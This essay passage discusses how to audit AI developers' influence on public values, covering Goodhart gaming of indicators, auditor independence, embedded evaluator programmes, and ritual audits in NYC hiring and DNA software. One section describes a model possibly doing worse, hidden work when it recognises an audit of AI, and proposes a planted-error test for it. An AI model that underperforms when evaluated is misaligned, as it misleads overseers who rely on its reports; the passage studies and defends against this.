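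This evidence makes it hard to believe that AI campaigns have moved large numbers of voters. But an auditor of collective values is at least as interested in influence that no campaign ordered. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports that millions of Americans turn to AI for information about elections. These people start the conversations themselves, so nobody has to win their attention, and their questions don't appear in records of campaign spending.

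Tadepalli's comparison of polls with results would miss most influence of this kind. If assistants had gradually moved voters over the previous two years, the polls would already have included the change. A four-point polling error could also hide a one-point effect in the final weeks. Influence is hardest to detect in population data when it is small for each person, spread over years and shared by nearly everyone, because it then causes no sudden change and leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

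This reply has its own weakness, because the data would look the same if AI had no influence. An auditor can at least rule out large effects. If a series of good surveys could have detected a five-point shift in opinion but found none, AI probably hasn't shifted public opinion by that much, unless something else offset its effect.

### When people can aim at the indicator

An indicator can stop working once people know about it. The use of "delve" fell after the word became notorious as a sign of AI writing. In the last six months of Yakura and colleagues' data, its use was 15% below the synthetic control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a general sample. An auditor who measured AI's influence by "delve" alone would now report that the influence was negative. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word because it made them sound like a chatbot, and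 OpenAI's later models also use it less. Other words typical of AI writing, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed above their expected levels.

This could have happened without anyone cheating, but a developer under audit has a motive to game the measure deliberately. If an auditor judged AI's influence by a published list of 20 words, the developer could train its assistant to avoid all 20 without changing anything else about it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle in economics that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

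Detection tests for surveys have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues' tests caught every agent that six invited experts built without knowing the tests. The agent they missed had a designer who could study the tests and practise on them. They therefore recommend that researchers vary their tests and keep developing new ones. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) finds that detectors can identify answers written entirely by AI but do little better than chance when an agent completes the survey. Looking for patterns across all of a respondent's answers raised the chance of ranking an AI respondent as more suspicious than a human one from 61% to 75%, but designers of new agents can study those patterns too.

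An auditor could keep her indicators secret until the audit is over. She might choose 200 words and 30 survey questions, publish a cryptographic commitment to the list, and reveal the list with her findings. The developer couldn't target indicators it didn't know, and the commitment would prevent her from changing them after seeing the data. She would need a new list for each audit, which would make it harder to compare results from year to year. Until she revealed the list, the developer and the public would have to trust that she had chosen it fairly.

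## Auditor independence and who checks the auditor

The public has to trust an auditor when she keeps her indicators secret, chooses a baseline, or interprets an ambiguous answer. Yet the developer usually chooses her and may also pay her, and a field experiment in India shows how much such arrangements can affect an audit.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the regulator. Auditors have to renew their certification every two years, can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants were paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were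 probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
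- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also repeated some readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. There, 29% of audit readings falsely put pollution within the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules lowered that rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to more honest firms joining. Plants under the new rules responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants,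 which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone rechecks their readings. A plant that can't choose its auditor can still pay it on the side if nobody rechecks the readings. An AI developer that paid into a central fund but still picked its own auditor therefore couldn't assume it would get the same results as in Gujarat.

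The experiment also relied on something a second person could measure, as an auditor's work on process conformance often does. For example, another team could re-sort 20 of the 100 reasons that staff sorted by hand in the fictional consultation. For outcome assurance, a second team could repeat the auditor's calculations but would also lack the no-AI answers.

### Bias without lying

Payment can bias auditors even when they are trying to be honest and would not knowingly invent a pollution reading. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for another company. In a related experiment, students playing auditors valued a business in their client's favour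 even when researchers rewarded them for impartial estimates.

Paying auditors for accuracy may deter lying more than it corrects this bias, because a biased auditor already believes she is accurate. Participants in these experiments played imaginary roles for a short time, so the results don't show how large the bias is in practice. It could be smaller among real auditors because they have reputations to protect, or larger because they have fees to lose.

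Such bias can easily affect the audit of a consultation. Suppose 485 people clearly favour the developer's rule, 485 clearly oppose it, and 30 give answers such as "maybe, if it's careful". An auditor who reads 20 of the 30 as yes will confirm that a majority, 505 of 1,000, favours the rule. She may do this without lying, or even noticing that she is giving her client the benefit of the doubt.

### Who evaluates AI developers now

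In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the six METR employees with equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require METR to redact sensitive information but can't veto its conclusions.

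Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but it pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

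METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, an error that auditors of public consultations should look for too. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

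The public can't check all of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, so readers can know how much they are taking on trust, even though they can't see the redacted evidence.

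Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges says that similar ties would probably disqualify an accountant. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access. METR's published criticisms are evidence against the charge, but they can't show whether outsiders would have been harsher. A second team without those ties could repeat part of the work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

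#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme in November 2026, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access, but Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception. It accepts no fee, though OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

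Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also let the company ask assessors to delay publication.

An assessor can depend on a developer without taking its money. Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because it hopes to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, and the details aren't final. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this arrangement to contract work and mentions a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion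 before Goodfire turned it down.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

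Restrictions on interviews would seriously hamper an auditor of values, because employees may be the only people who know about work that nobody logged. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee of the fictional developer told an auditor that a model had secretly worded the survey question, and no draft survived. Under Apollo's terms, if the developer refused to confirm this, the auditor could report the refusal and how it limited her conclusions, but not what the employee had said.

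#### Do these programmes cover values?

The assessment scopes OpenAI has published don't cover how it sets its models' values. Its assessors will examine whether models work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors would detect this. The assessors take those intentions as given, whereas an auditor of value-setting would examine where they came from.

Anthropic describes a broader role in which embedded evaluators can follow the decisions that govern how it builds its models. Those could include decisions about Claude's constitution, but METR's published assessments of Anthropic concern risk. An auditor could use the same kind of access to examine values if a developer added them to the audit's scope.

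### What access an audit needs

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. For the fictional consultation, the main ones would let an auditor learn different things:

| Access | What the auditor can examine | What she could learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | The system's answers to her prompts | Whether the assistant seems to follow the rule |
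| White-box | The model's internal workings, which she can also modify | Whether the sorting model has a tendency that its ordinary answers hide |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, data and internal test results | Who worded the question and what instructions the sorting model had |

Black-box tests are limited even for judging behaviour. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the results depend on which ones the auditor chooses, and a developer that knows the tests can fix the model's answers to those prompts alone. The auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If an assistant refuses to discuss euthanasia, she can't tell whether its training failed or a separate filter blocked the subject.

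Black-box access has a more basic problem in an audit of values. Two assistants could answer every prompt identically, although one follows a rule that 600 people supported and the other follows a rule that an AI invented. The auditor couldn't tell which was which by questioning them, so she needs outside-the-box access to the source records and drafts.

The auditor should also start before the developer writes its rule, because an auditor who arrives later can only reconstruct how staff chose the question. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that tests of a finished model miss risks that arise during development, and that many risks depend on the procedures around a model as much as on the model itself.

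Developers worry that wider access will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that would reduce this risk, in which auditors run any test they like on a model but can't copy it. Auditors of past consultations may need less access to the assistant itself, because most of their evidence is in the developer's records.

### When the auditor also uses AI

Rules against owning shares or taking fees can't remove one kind of dependence peculiar to auditing AI influence. The auditor has probably used AI for years, and it may have shaped her sense of what is neutral. She relies on that sense when she decides, for example, whether it is neutral to ask if an assistant should "share its honest view". Breathing dirty air doesn't affect a pollution auditor's meter, but an audit of AI influence depends partly on the auditor's own judgement, which using AI may have affected.

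Hiring only people who have never used AI would leave very few candidates, many of whom would know too little about it to do the audit. The auditor could instead ask heavy and light users of AI to judge the survey's wording separately. If the two groups disagreed, she would know the judgement depended on who made it. Even if they agreed, AI could have influenced both groups, since it also affects people who rarely use it.

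The auditor will be tempted to use AI to read the evidence, especially in a consultation with tens of thousands of answers, but a model might do worse work on an audit of AI than on other tasks, without any sign of this in its output. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation or oversight, so the auditor can't assume that a model will read audit evidence as carefully as other material.

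A model could mislead an auditor in this way even if all its output were true. Suppose the sorting software in the example dropped the conditions that 150 of the 600 supporters had set, and the auditor uses a model to find them. Working normally, the model finds 120, which leaves 480 apparent unconditional supporters, too few for a majority. If it searches less thoroughly and finds only 75, the auditor counts 525 and wrongly confirms a majority for an unconditional rule.

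She can test for this problem by changing only how she describes the work. She adds 50 answers with known conditions to the file, then gives the model the same job twice in separate sessions, once as an audit of an AI developer and once as routine customer research. If it finds 40 of the planted conditions in the customer research but only 25 in the audit, she shouldn't rely on the model. Finding 40 both times would be reassuring, although a model that detected the test might search more thoroughly than usual.

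### Who checks the last auditor?

In Gujarat, engineering colleges checked the auditors. But every auditor seems to need another auditor, and the same applies to the colleges and to anyone who checks them.

Adding checkers helps only as far as they make different mistakes. Suppose each checker has a chance p of missing a fault independently, and there is also a chance c that all of them miss it for a shared reason, such as a habit of thought they picked up from the same AI. After k checkers, the chance that the fault survives is

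c + (1 − c)pᵏ.

If there is a 5% chance that a shared weakness makes every checker miss a fault, and otherwise each checker has an independent 20% chance of missing it, the fault has a 24% chance of getting past one checker and about a 6% chance of getting past three. Adding more checkers with the same weakness can't reduce that chance below 5%, so after the first few it is better to find checkers with different weaknesses than to hire more of the same kind.

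#### Evidence that anyone can recheck

The chain of auditors matters less if outsiders can check the evidence themselves. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of AI risk is too immature for the public to rely on experts' private judgements. She also points out that companies rarely make safety claims clear enough to verify.

A consultation is better suited to public checking because a developer can publish a precise protocol, and the public's answers are less commercially sensitive than the developer's training methods. The developer would have to remove personal details, but it would have little excuse for redactions as heavy as those in METR's report on Anthropic. A critic with the answers and a publicly checkable log could recount the answers and confirm the majority without needing permission.

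#### Auditors with opposed interests

The developer could also let opponents and supporters of its rule audit the same consultation. If both sides confirm that 600 people said yes, a preference for or against the rule can't explain their agreement. If they disagree about 30 answers, others can check those 30.

Auditors who check each other must have opposing interests on the question under audit. Two competing AI companies might enjoy finding fault with each other, but both benefit if the public believes that consultations keep AI under control. Opponents can also share a weakness, for example if both use the same model to read the consultation answers. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any blind spot it has could affect its assessments of both.

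#### Random assignment and rechecks

An independent body could apply the Gujarat system to AI by collecting money from developers, assigning auditors at random and paying a second team to repeat some of their work. If the second team repeats a random 20% of an auditor's work, the chance of repeating at least one false finding is about 89% when she has falsified ten findings, but only 20% when she has falsified one. The second team should therefore always repeat any finding that could reverse the overall result, and choose the rest at random.

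Random assignment works less well when there are few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and the colleges that checked them never audited the same class of plants. Only a few organisations now evaluate advanced AI from the inside, so a rechecker might well know the auditor or hope to work with her. For consultations, university survey researchers could do much of the rechecking without competing for the main audits.

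### How programmers limited a similar regress

Computer scientists have faced a version of this problem since Ken Thompson's lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine code that computers run. Thompson showed that a compiler could be altered to add a secret way in whenever it translated a login program, and to copy the alteration into any new version of itself. Programmers could then delete the alteration from the compiler's source code, and the old compiler would still put it back each time it translated that code. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, and a tool for inspecting the machine code could be compromised in the same way, because it would also have come from a compiler.

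David Wheeler developed a test called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler, whose machine code will probably look different but which should behave as the source code says.
2. Use the new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

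If the suspect compiler was built by an earlier copy of itself and is a faithful translation of its source code, the two files should be identical. A hidden trick would make them differ, unless the unrelated compiler contained a matching trick. Wheeler later applied the test to GCC, a widely used compiler.

The unrelated compiler can contain bugs or even malicious code, as long as it doesn't carry out the same attack as the suspect compiler. An attacker therefore has to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, and testing with more compilers makes that harder. But the programmer still has to trust the computer that runs the test and the program that compares the files. A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code, which may contain faults.

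The method also works well for simple software. An auditor can count the 1,000 labels with two programs written by separate teams and expect the same total. It works less well for AI that reads paragraphs, because no source code defines the correct reading. Two models will sometimes disagree even when neither has been tampered with, and models from separate developers can share mistakes, as the experiments on summaries and minority views showed.

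Separate tools are still useful for deciding what people should read. Suppose models from two developers disagree about 80 of 1,000 answers. People should read all 80, along with a random sample of the 920 on which the models agree, because any shared mistakes will be among the 920. If people read a sample of 60 and find no errors, the auditor can be about 95% confident that both models misread fewer than 5% of the 920, or about 46 answers. If there are still about 600 yes answers after people check the other 80, 46 mistakes wouldn't reverse the majority, but they could reverse a majority of 520.

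## When audits become ritual

An auditor can be independent, well paid and regularly rechecked and still examine the wrong things. If a developer's protocol requires only that staff sign a form, a second team can confirm only that they signed it. Ritual compliance means meeting an audit's formal requirements without serving its purpose. Scholars have argued for three decades about whether auditing tends to become ritual, and studies of how hiring and DNA software are audited now provide some evidence.

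### The audit society

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made the best-known case that it does in a 1994 paper and a 1997 book, both called *The Audit Society*. Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, gives a detailed and hostile account of the paper. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Investors can't watch managers themselves, so they rely on auditors to check the accounts. British governments extended this model to public services that they had made more independent but still wanted to control.
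2. People then wanted assurance about things that auditors can't easily test, such as whether a hospital treats its patients well.
3. Organisations therefore built systems that auditors could inspect, with written targets, procedures and records.
4. Auditors checked those systems instead of the work itself.
5. The public took the audits as assurance about the work. Auditors could charge for this higher expectation, and regulators appeared to be in control.
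6. When people felt anxious about control, they asked for more auditing, because hardly anyone could tell whether the earlier audits had succeeded.

Power compares auditing to a ritual because it can make managers comfortable with a danger without reducing it.

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a related explanation in 1977. In their account, organisations adopt departments, plans and evaluation procedures partly because outsiders consider them proper. These structures often suit the work badly, so organisations keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Staff carry on as before, the formal structure earns the organisation legitimacy, and everyone avoids the close inspection that would expose the gap. Power also worries about the opposite outcome, in which people change their work to suit the auditor.

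#### What the critics say

Maltby first complains that Power never defines an audit. He argues that what auditors do matters less than how people use the idea, so his thesis covers both hospital audits and company accounts. Maltby mockingly adds a personal trainer's "training audit". A claim that broad is hard to test. She also points out that standards have purposes besides giving auditors something to check, such as identifying electrical products that could electrocute people.

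Her historical evidence is more damaging to Power's account. In the cotton companies of nineteenth-century Oldham, small shareholders used amateur auditors to get accurate figures, apparently with success, and relied heavily on the audited accounts that local newspapers published. Power's account leaves out people like these, as well as employees and creditors who could have cut their losses if an auditor had warned them sooner. Even an audit that a company pays for can embarrass it, as Ernst & Young's did in 1997 when it disclosed lethal dangers to workers making Nike shoes in Vietnam.

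Maltby also cites Hood and colleagues, who studied public management in eight countries and found that the role of audit had declined. They suggested that Power had selected his cases by their outcome, and a study that includes only failed audits will find that audits fail.

Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, discusses this criticism, along with the criticisms that he concentrated on the UK and never explained what keeps such auditing going. He answers the last with a model from *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019). In this model, keeping an audit trail trains people to think in terms of what they can document, so they go on producing these records even while they complain about them. He also says there that auditing doesn't inherently undermine an organisation's values and may enhance them.

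The model offers a mechanism for ritual audits but can't show how common they are. To learn that, researchers need cases they didn't choose because the audits had failed. The Gujarat experiment helps because it randomly assigned plants to the new rules. Those rules made auditors' reports far more truthful and led plants to pollute less. Auditing in Gujarat had been partly a ritual, and better rules made it much less of one, which suggests that the danger Power identified is real but not inevitable.

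### New York's hiring audits

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them every year, and must publish the results and notify applicants. The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum and doesn't require employers to fix a biased tool.

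For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The roughly 95% without a report weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist" or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer without a report may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may be withholding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers call it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law.

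Employers may have published mainly their good audit results. Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but *Null Compliance* cites auditors who said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Auditors also had a lot of freedom in choosing data. In *Auditing Work* (2024), a study based on interviews with 16 people who worked under the law, one auditor said it would be very easy to pick rows of data that gave "stellar results", though auditors denied doing so. Another described a client that had no data on applicants' gender and assumed an even split.

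*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later collected 116 audits from 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure because each audit contains many ratios. Missing data is a bigger concern, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

The researchers calculated worst-case bounds, like those for the missing no-AI answers, to see how much this could matter. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but another 40 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, it advanced 45 of 140 women, and the ratio is only 0.64. If it advanced all 40, the ratio is 1.21. Under the worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled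 the others, the figure falls to 28%.

A few audits provide almost no information about the tool. The law allows auditors to use test data when there is too little real data, and some auditors gave invented applicants random scores. One auditor judged whether tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

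City officials rarely caught such problems. The State Comptroller audited their enforcement of the law and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department responsible. That department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, though it has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The city also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026), so the problem of self-declared scope extends beyond private employers.

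### DNA software that met the standard

New York's law left a lot undefined. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines a more detailed technical standard, ASB 018, for software that American crime laboratories use on DNA. The software estimates how strongly a sample, often a mixture from several people, points to a particular person. Each laboratory has to run its own tests of the software before using it on real cases. Under the standard, these tests are meant to show which kinds of sample the software handles reliably, so that laboratories don't use it on others.

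The researchers examined five test reports from four laboratories. On a permissive reading, all five complied, but none described an observed failure as unacceptable or used failures to rule out any type of sample.

A test can meet the requirements and still not show whether the software is accurate enough for real cases. An analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to a sample. Two laboratories ran accuracy tests with the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. When a New York laboratory used its analysts' estimates, these were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. Maryland's state police found that the software missed true contributors up to 16% of the time. They reported that it had performed "as expected", but they had not said beforehand what rate would be too high.

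ASB 018 permits this partly because it requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of miscounting contributors, which they can do without setting a threshold. The standard also lists accuracy and user input separately, so a laboratory can test each alone and never find out how often analysts' mistakes lead to wrong results.

This is evidence of what the standard allows but not of what it causes, because three of the five reports predate it and only one claims to follow it. All five concern the same program, and an official assessor might read the requirements more strictly than Jin and colleagues did.

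Whether an audit is vague or specific can still matter a great deal to a defendant. A defence lawyer can use a recorded limit, but can do little with a statement that the software performed as expected. One federal court counted compliance with standards including ASB 018 in favour of admitting the software's results. Two others excluded results because the samples fell outside limits that the laboratories' own tests had established.

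The European audits of online platforms had a similar weakness, because auditors with few benchmarks for effects on civic discourse mostly checked paperwork.

### How a values audit could go the same way

Employers can count whom they hire, and laboratories can mix DNA from known people. An auditor of AI influence can't measure the no-AI counterfactual, so she has an even stronger reason to check whatever the developer can document. In the fictional consultation, that could mean three ticks on a form:

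| What the auditor ticks | How AI could still have changed the rule | A check the developer could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer consulted 1,000 people | Software dropped a condition that 150 of them had set | A random sample of participants reads the draft rule and says what is missing |
| Staff signed a form saying that they had sorted 100 reasons by hand | They copied the AI's labels | A second team sorts 20 of the 100 without seeing any labels |
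| A manager stated that no AI was used | He didn't ask his staff, or didn't count translation software | The auditor compares his statement with drafts, software records and staff interviews |

A statement that no AI was used is useful only if someone who had used AI might refuse to sign it. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a staff member used AI, and that anyone who didn't would sign. If 95% of those who did would sign anyway, a signature lowers that probability to only 49%. If half of them would refuse, it lowers it to 33%.

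The developer may also decide what the statement covers, as employers do in New York. If the protocol bans AI that "substantially assists" with drafting, a staff member who rewords a model's suggestion can say that the model helped only a little. The auditor would then have a true statement but wouldn't know how much of the question came from AI.

An audit can even make the consultation worse. Auditors can verify a count of yes and no answers much more easily than an interpretation of 1,000 paragraphs, so a developer that wants a clean report could stop asking for written reasons. Its next audit would have fewer findings, but nobody would learn that 150 people wanted the assistant to present the other side first.

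A consultation can also be decoupled from training. One team could run an exemplary consultation and publish the resulting rule while another team chose training examples with different aims. Every statement about the consultation would be true, but the assistant might not follow the published rule. To check for this, the auditor should trace at least one rule from the consultation answers through the training data to the assistant's behaviour.

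### In defence of paperwork

Formal requirements can still deter crude abuse. *Null Compliance* describes one employer that said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, because of the law. An analyst willing to paste 100 answers into a chatbot may hesitate if she then has to sign a statement that she didn't. Requirements can also lead companies to write things down for the first time. In *Auditing Work*, one auditor said the process left clients with a single document describing their AI system, and another said such a document helped staff see that they could have a say in how their company used AI.

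Later critics can also use the paperwork as evidence. Gerchick and colleagues could show how weak the New York audits were because the law had forced employers to publish numbers. The Comptroller's staff had the same reports, so they could find the problems the city had missed. If the fictional developer keeps its source records, a critic could discover the lost condition years after a careless auditor approved the rule.

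This defence depends on the records surviving. Some New York reports disappeared when new ones replaced them at the same web address, and one employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8. A tamper-evident log would reveal such a replacement, and independent copies would preserve the original.

A weak audit may be worse than none if a developer's audit certificate falsely reassures journalists and regulators and they stop asking questions. The paperwork is still worth keeping because others can use it to make their own checks, but a developer shouldn't cite it as evidence that AI hasn't influenced the public's views.

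### Telling a working audit from a ritual

An outsider can start by checking what the criteria say and who wrote them. According to *Auditing Work*, industry lobbying helped narrow New York's definition of a hiring tool so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. But keeping the audited company out of the drafting isn't enough. ASB 018 was loosely worded even though it came from a standards body whose procedures are meant to stop any one interest from dominating.

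It helps to ask what evidence would make the developer fail each criterion. If the protocol says that the developer "shall consider AI's effect on the question's wording", almost no evidence would. A stricter protocol could require the developer to run the randomised wording test and discard the AI's wording if the answers differed significantly. Testing each wording on about 1,600 people would probably be enough to detect a five-point effect.

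The auditor's past findings are also informative. Suppose one consultation in five has a material fault. An auditor who catches every fault would have only about a 1% chance of producing 20 clean reports in a row, so a record like that should worry readers. Three clean reports would mean little, since the same auditor would have a 51% chance of producing them. But developers may withhold bad reports, as some New York employers apparently did. Developers should announce each audit publicly when it begins, so that people notice if no report follows.

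A long list of adverse findings doesn't prove that an audit works. In the European platform audits, a missing document could be enough for a negative overall opinion. If all of an auditor's findings concern missing signatures, she may never have looked at how the developer turned answers into rules.

Adverse findings also need consequences. In a risk-limiting election audit, an unconvincing sample automatically leads to a full hand count. New York City's law requires no action after a poor impact ratio, and when Gerchick and colleagues published in June 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law. The fictional developer could commit in advance to suspending the rule and consulting the participants again if, for example, a full reading showed that at least 100 of the 600 supporters had set a condition that the rule ignores.

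The most direct test is to plant errors and see whether the auditor finds them, much as the Comptroller's staff tested the helpline with their own calls. An outside team could add ten errors to a copy of the developer's records, give the auditor that copy, and reveal the errors before she signs her report. Each error should be one that could change a rule, such as an altered answer, a condition missing from a summary, or a model's draft under a staff member's name. An auditor who catches 90% of such errors has a 93% chance of finding at least eight of the ten, while one who catches half has about a 5% chance.

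A test that plants faults for auditors to find needs a high pass mark, because even a very poor auditor may find one. If all 17 problems in New York were real and included the city's one finding, the city's reviewers caught about 6% of them. At that rate, they would still have a 45% chance of finding at least one of ten planted faults.

Planted faults test whether an auditor can check a process. If she also offers an opinion on whether AI changed the result, an outside team could test that opinion by deliberately influencing some participants. The team could run several pilot surveys with new, consenting participants. In each survey, a random half would first talk to a chatbot that argues for the developer's rule. The auditor would receive the answers from only one half, without knowing which, along with complete, genuine paperwork. If she approved the influenced halves as often as the others,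 her opinion on outcomes would be worthless, however carefully she had read the forms. Passing would show only that she can detect the effect of a recent conversation, which may look quite different from the effect of years of use.
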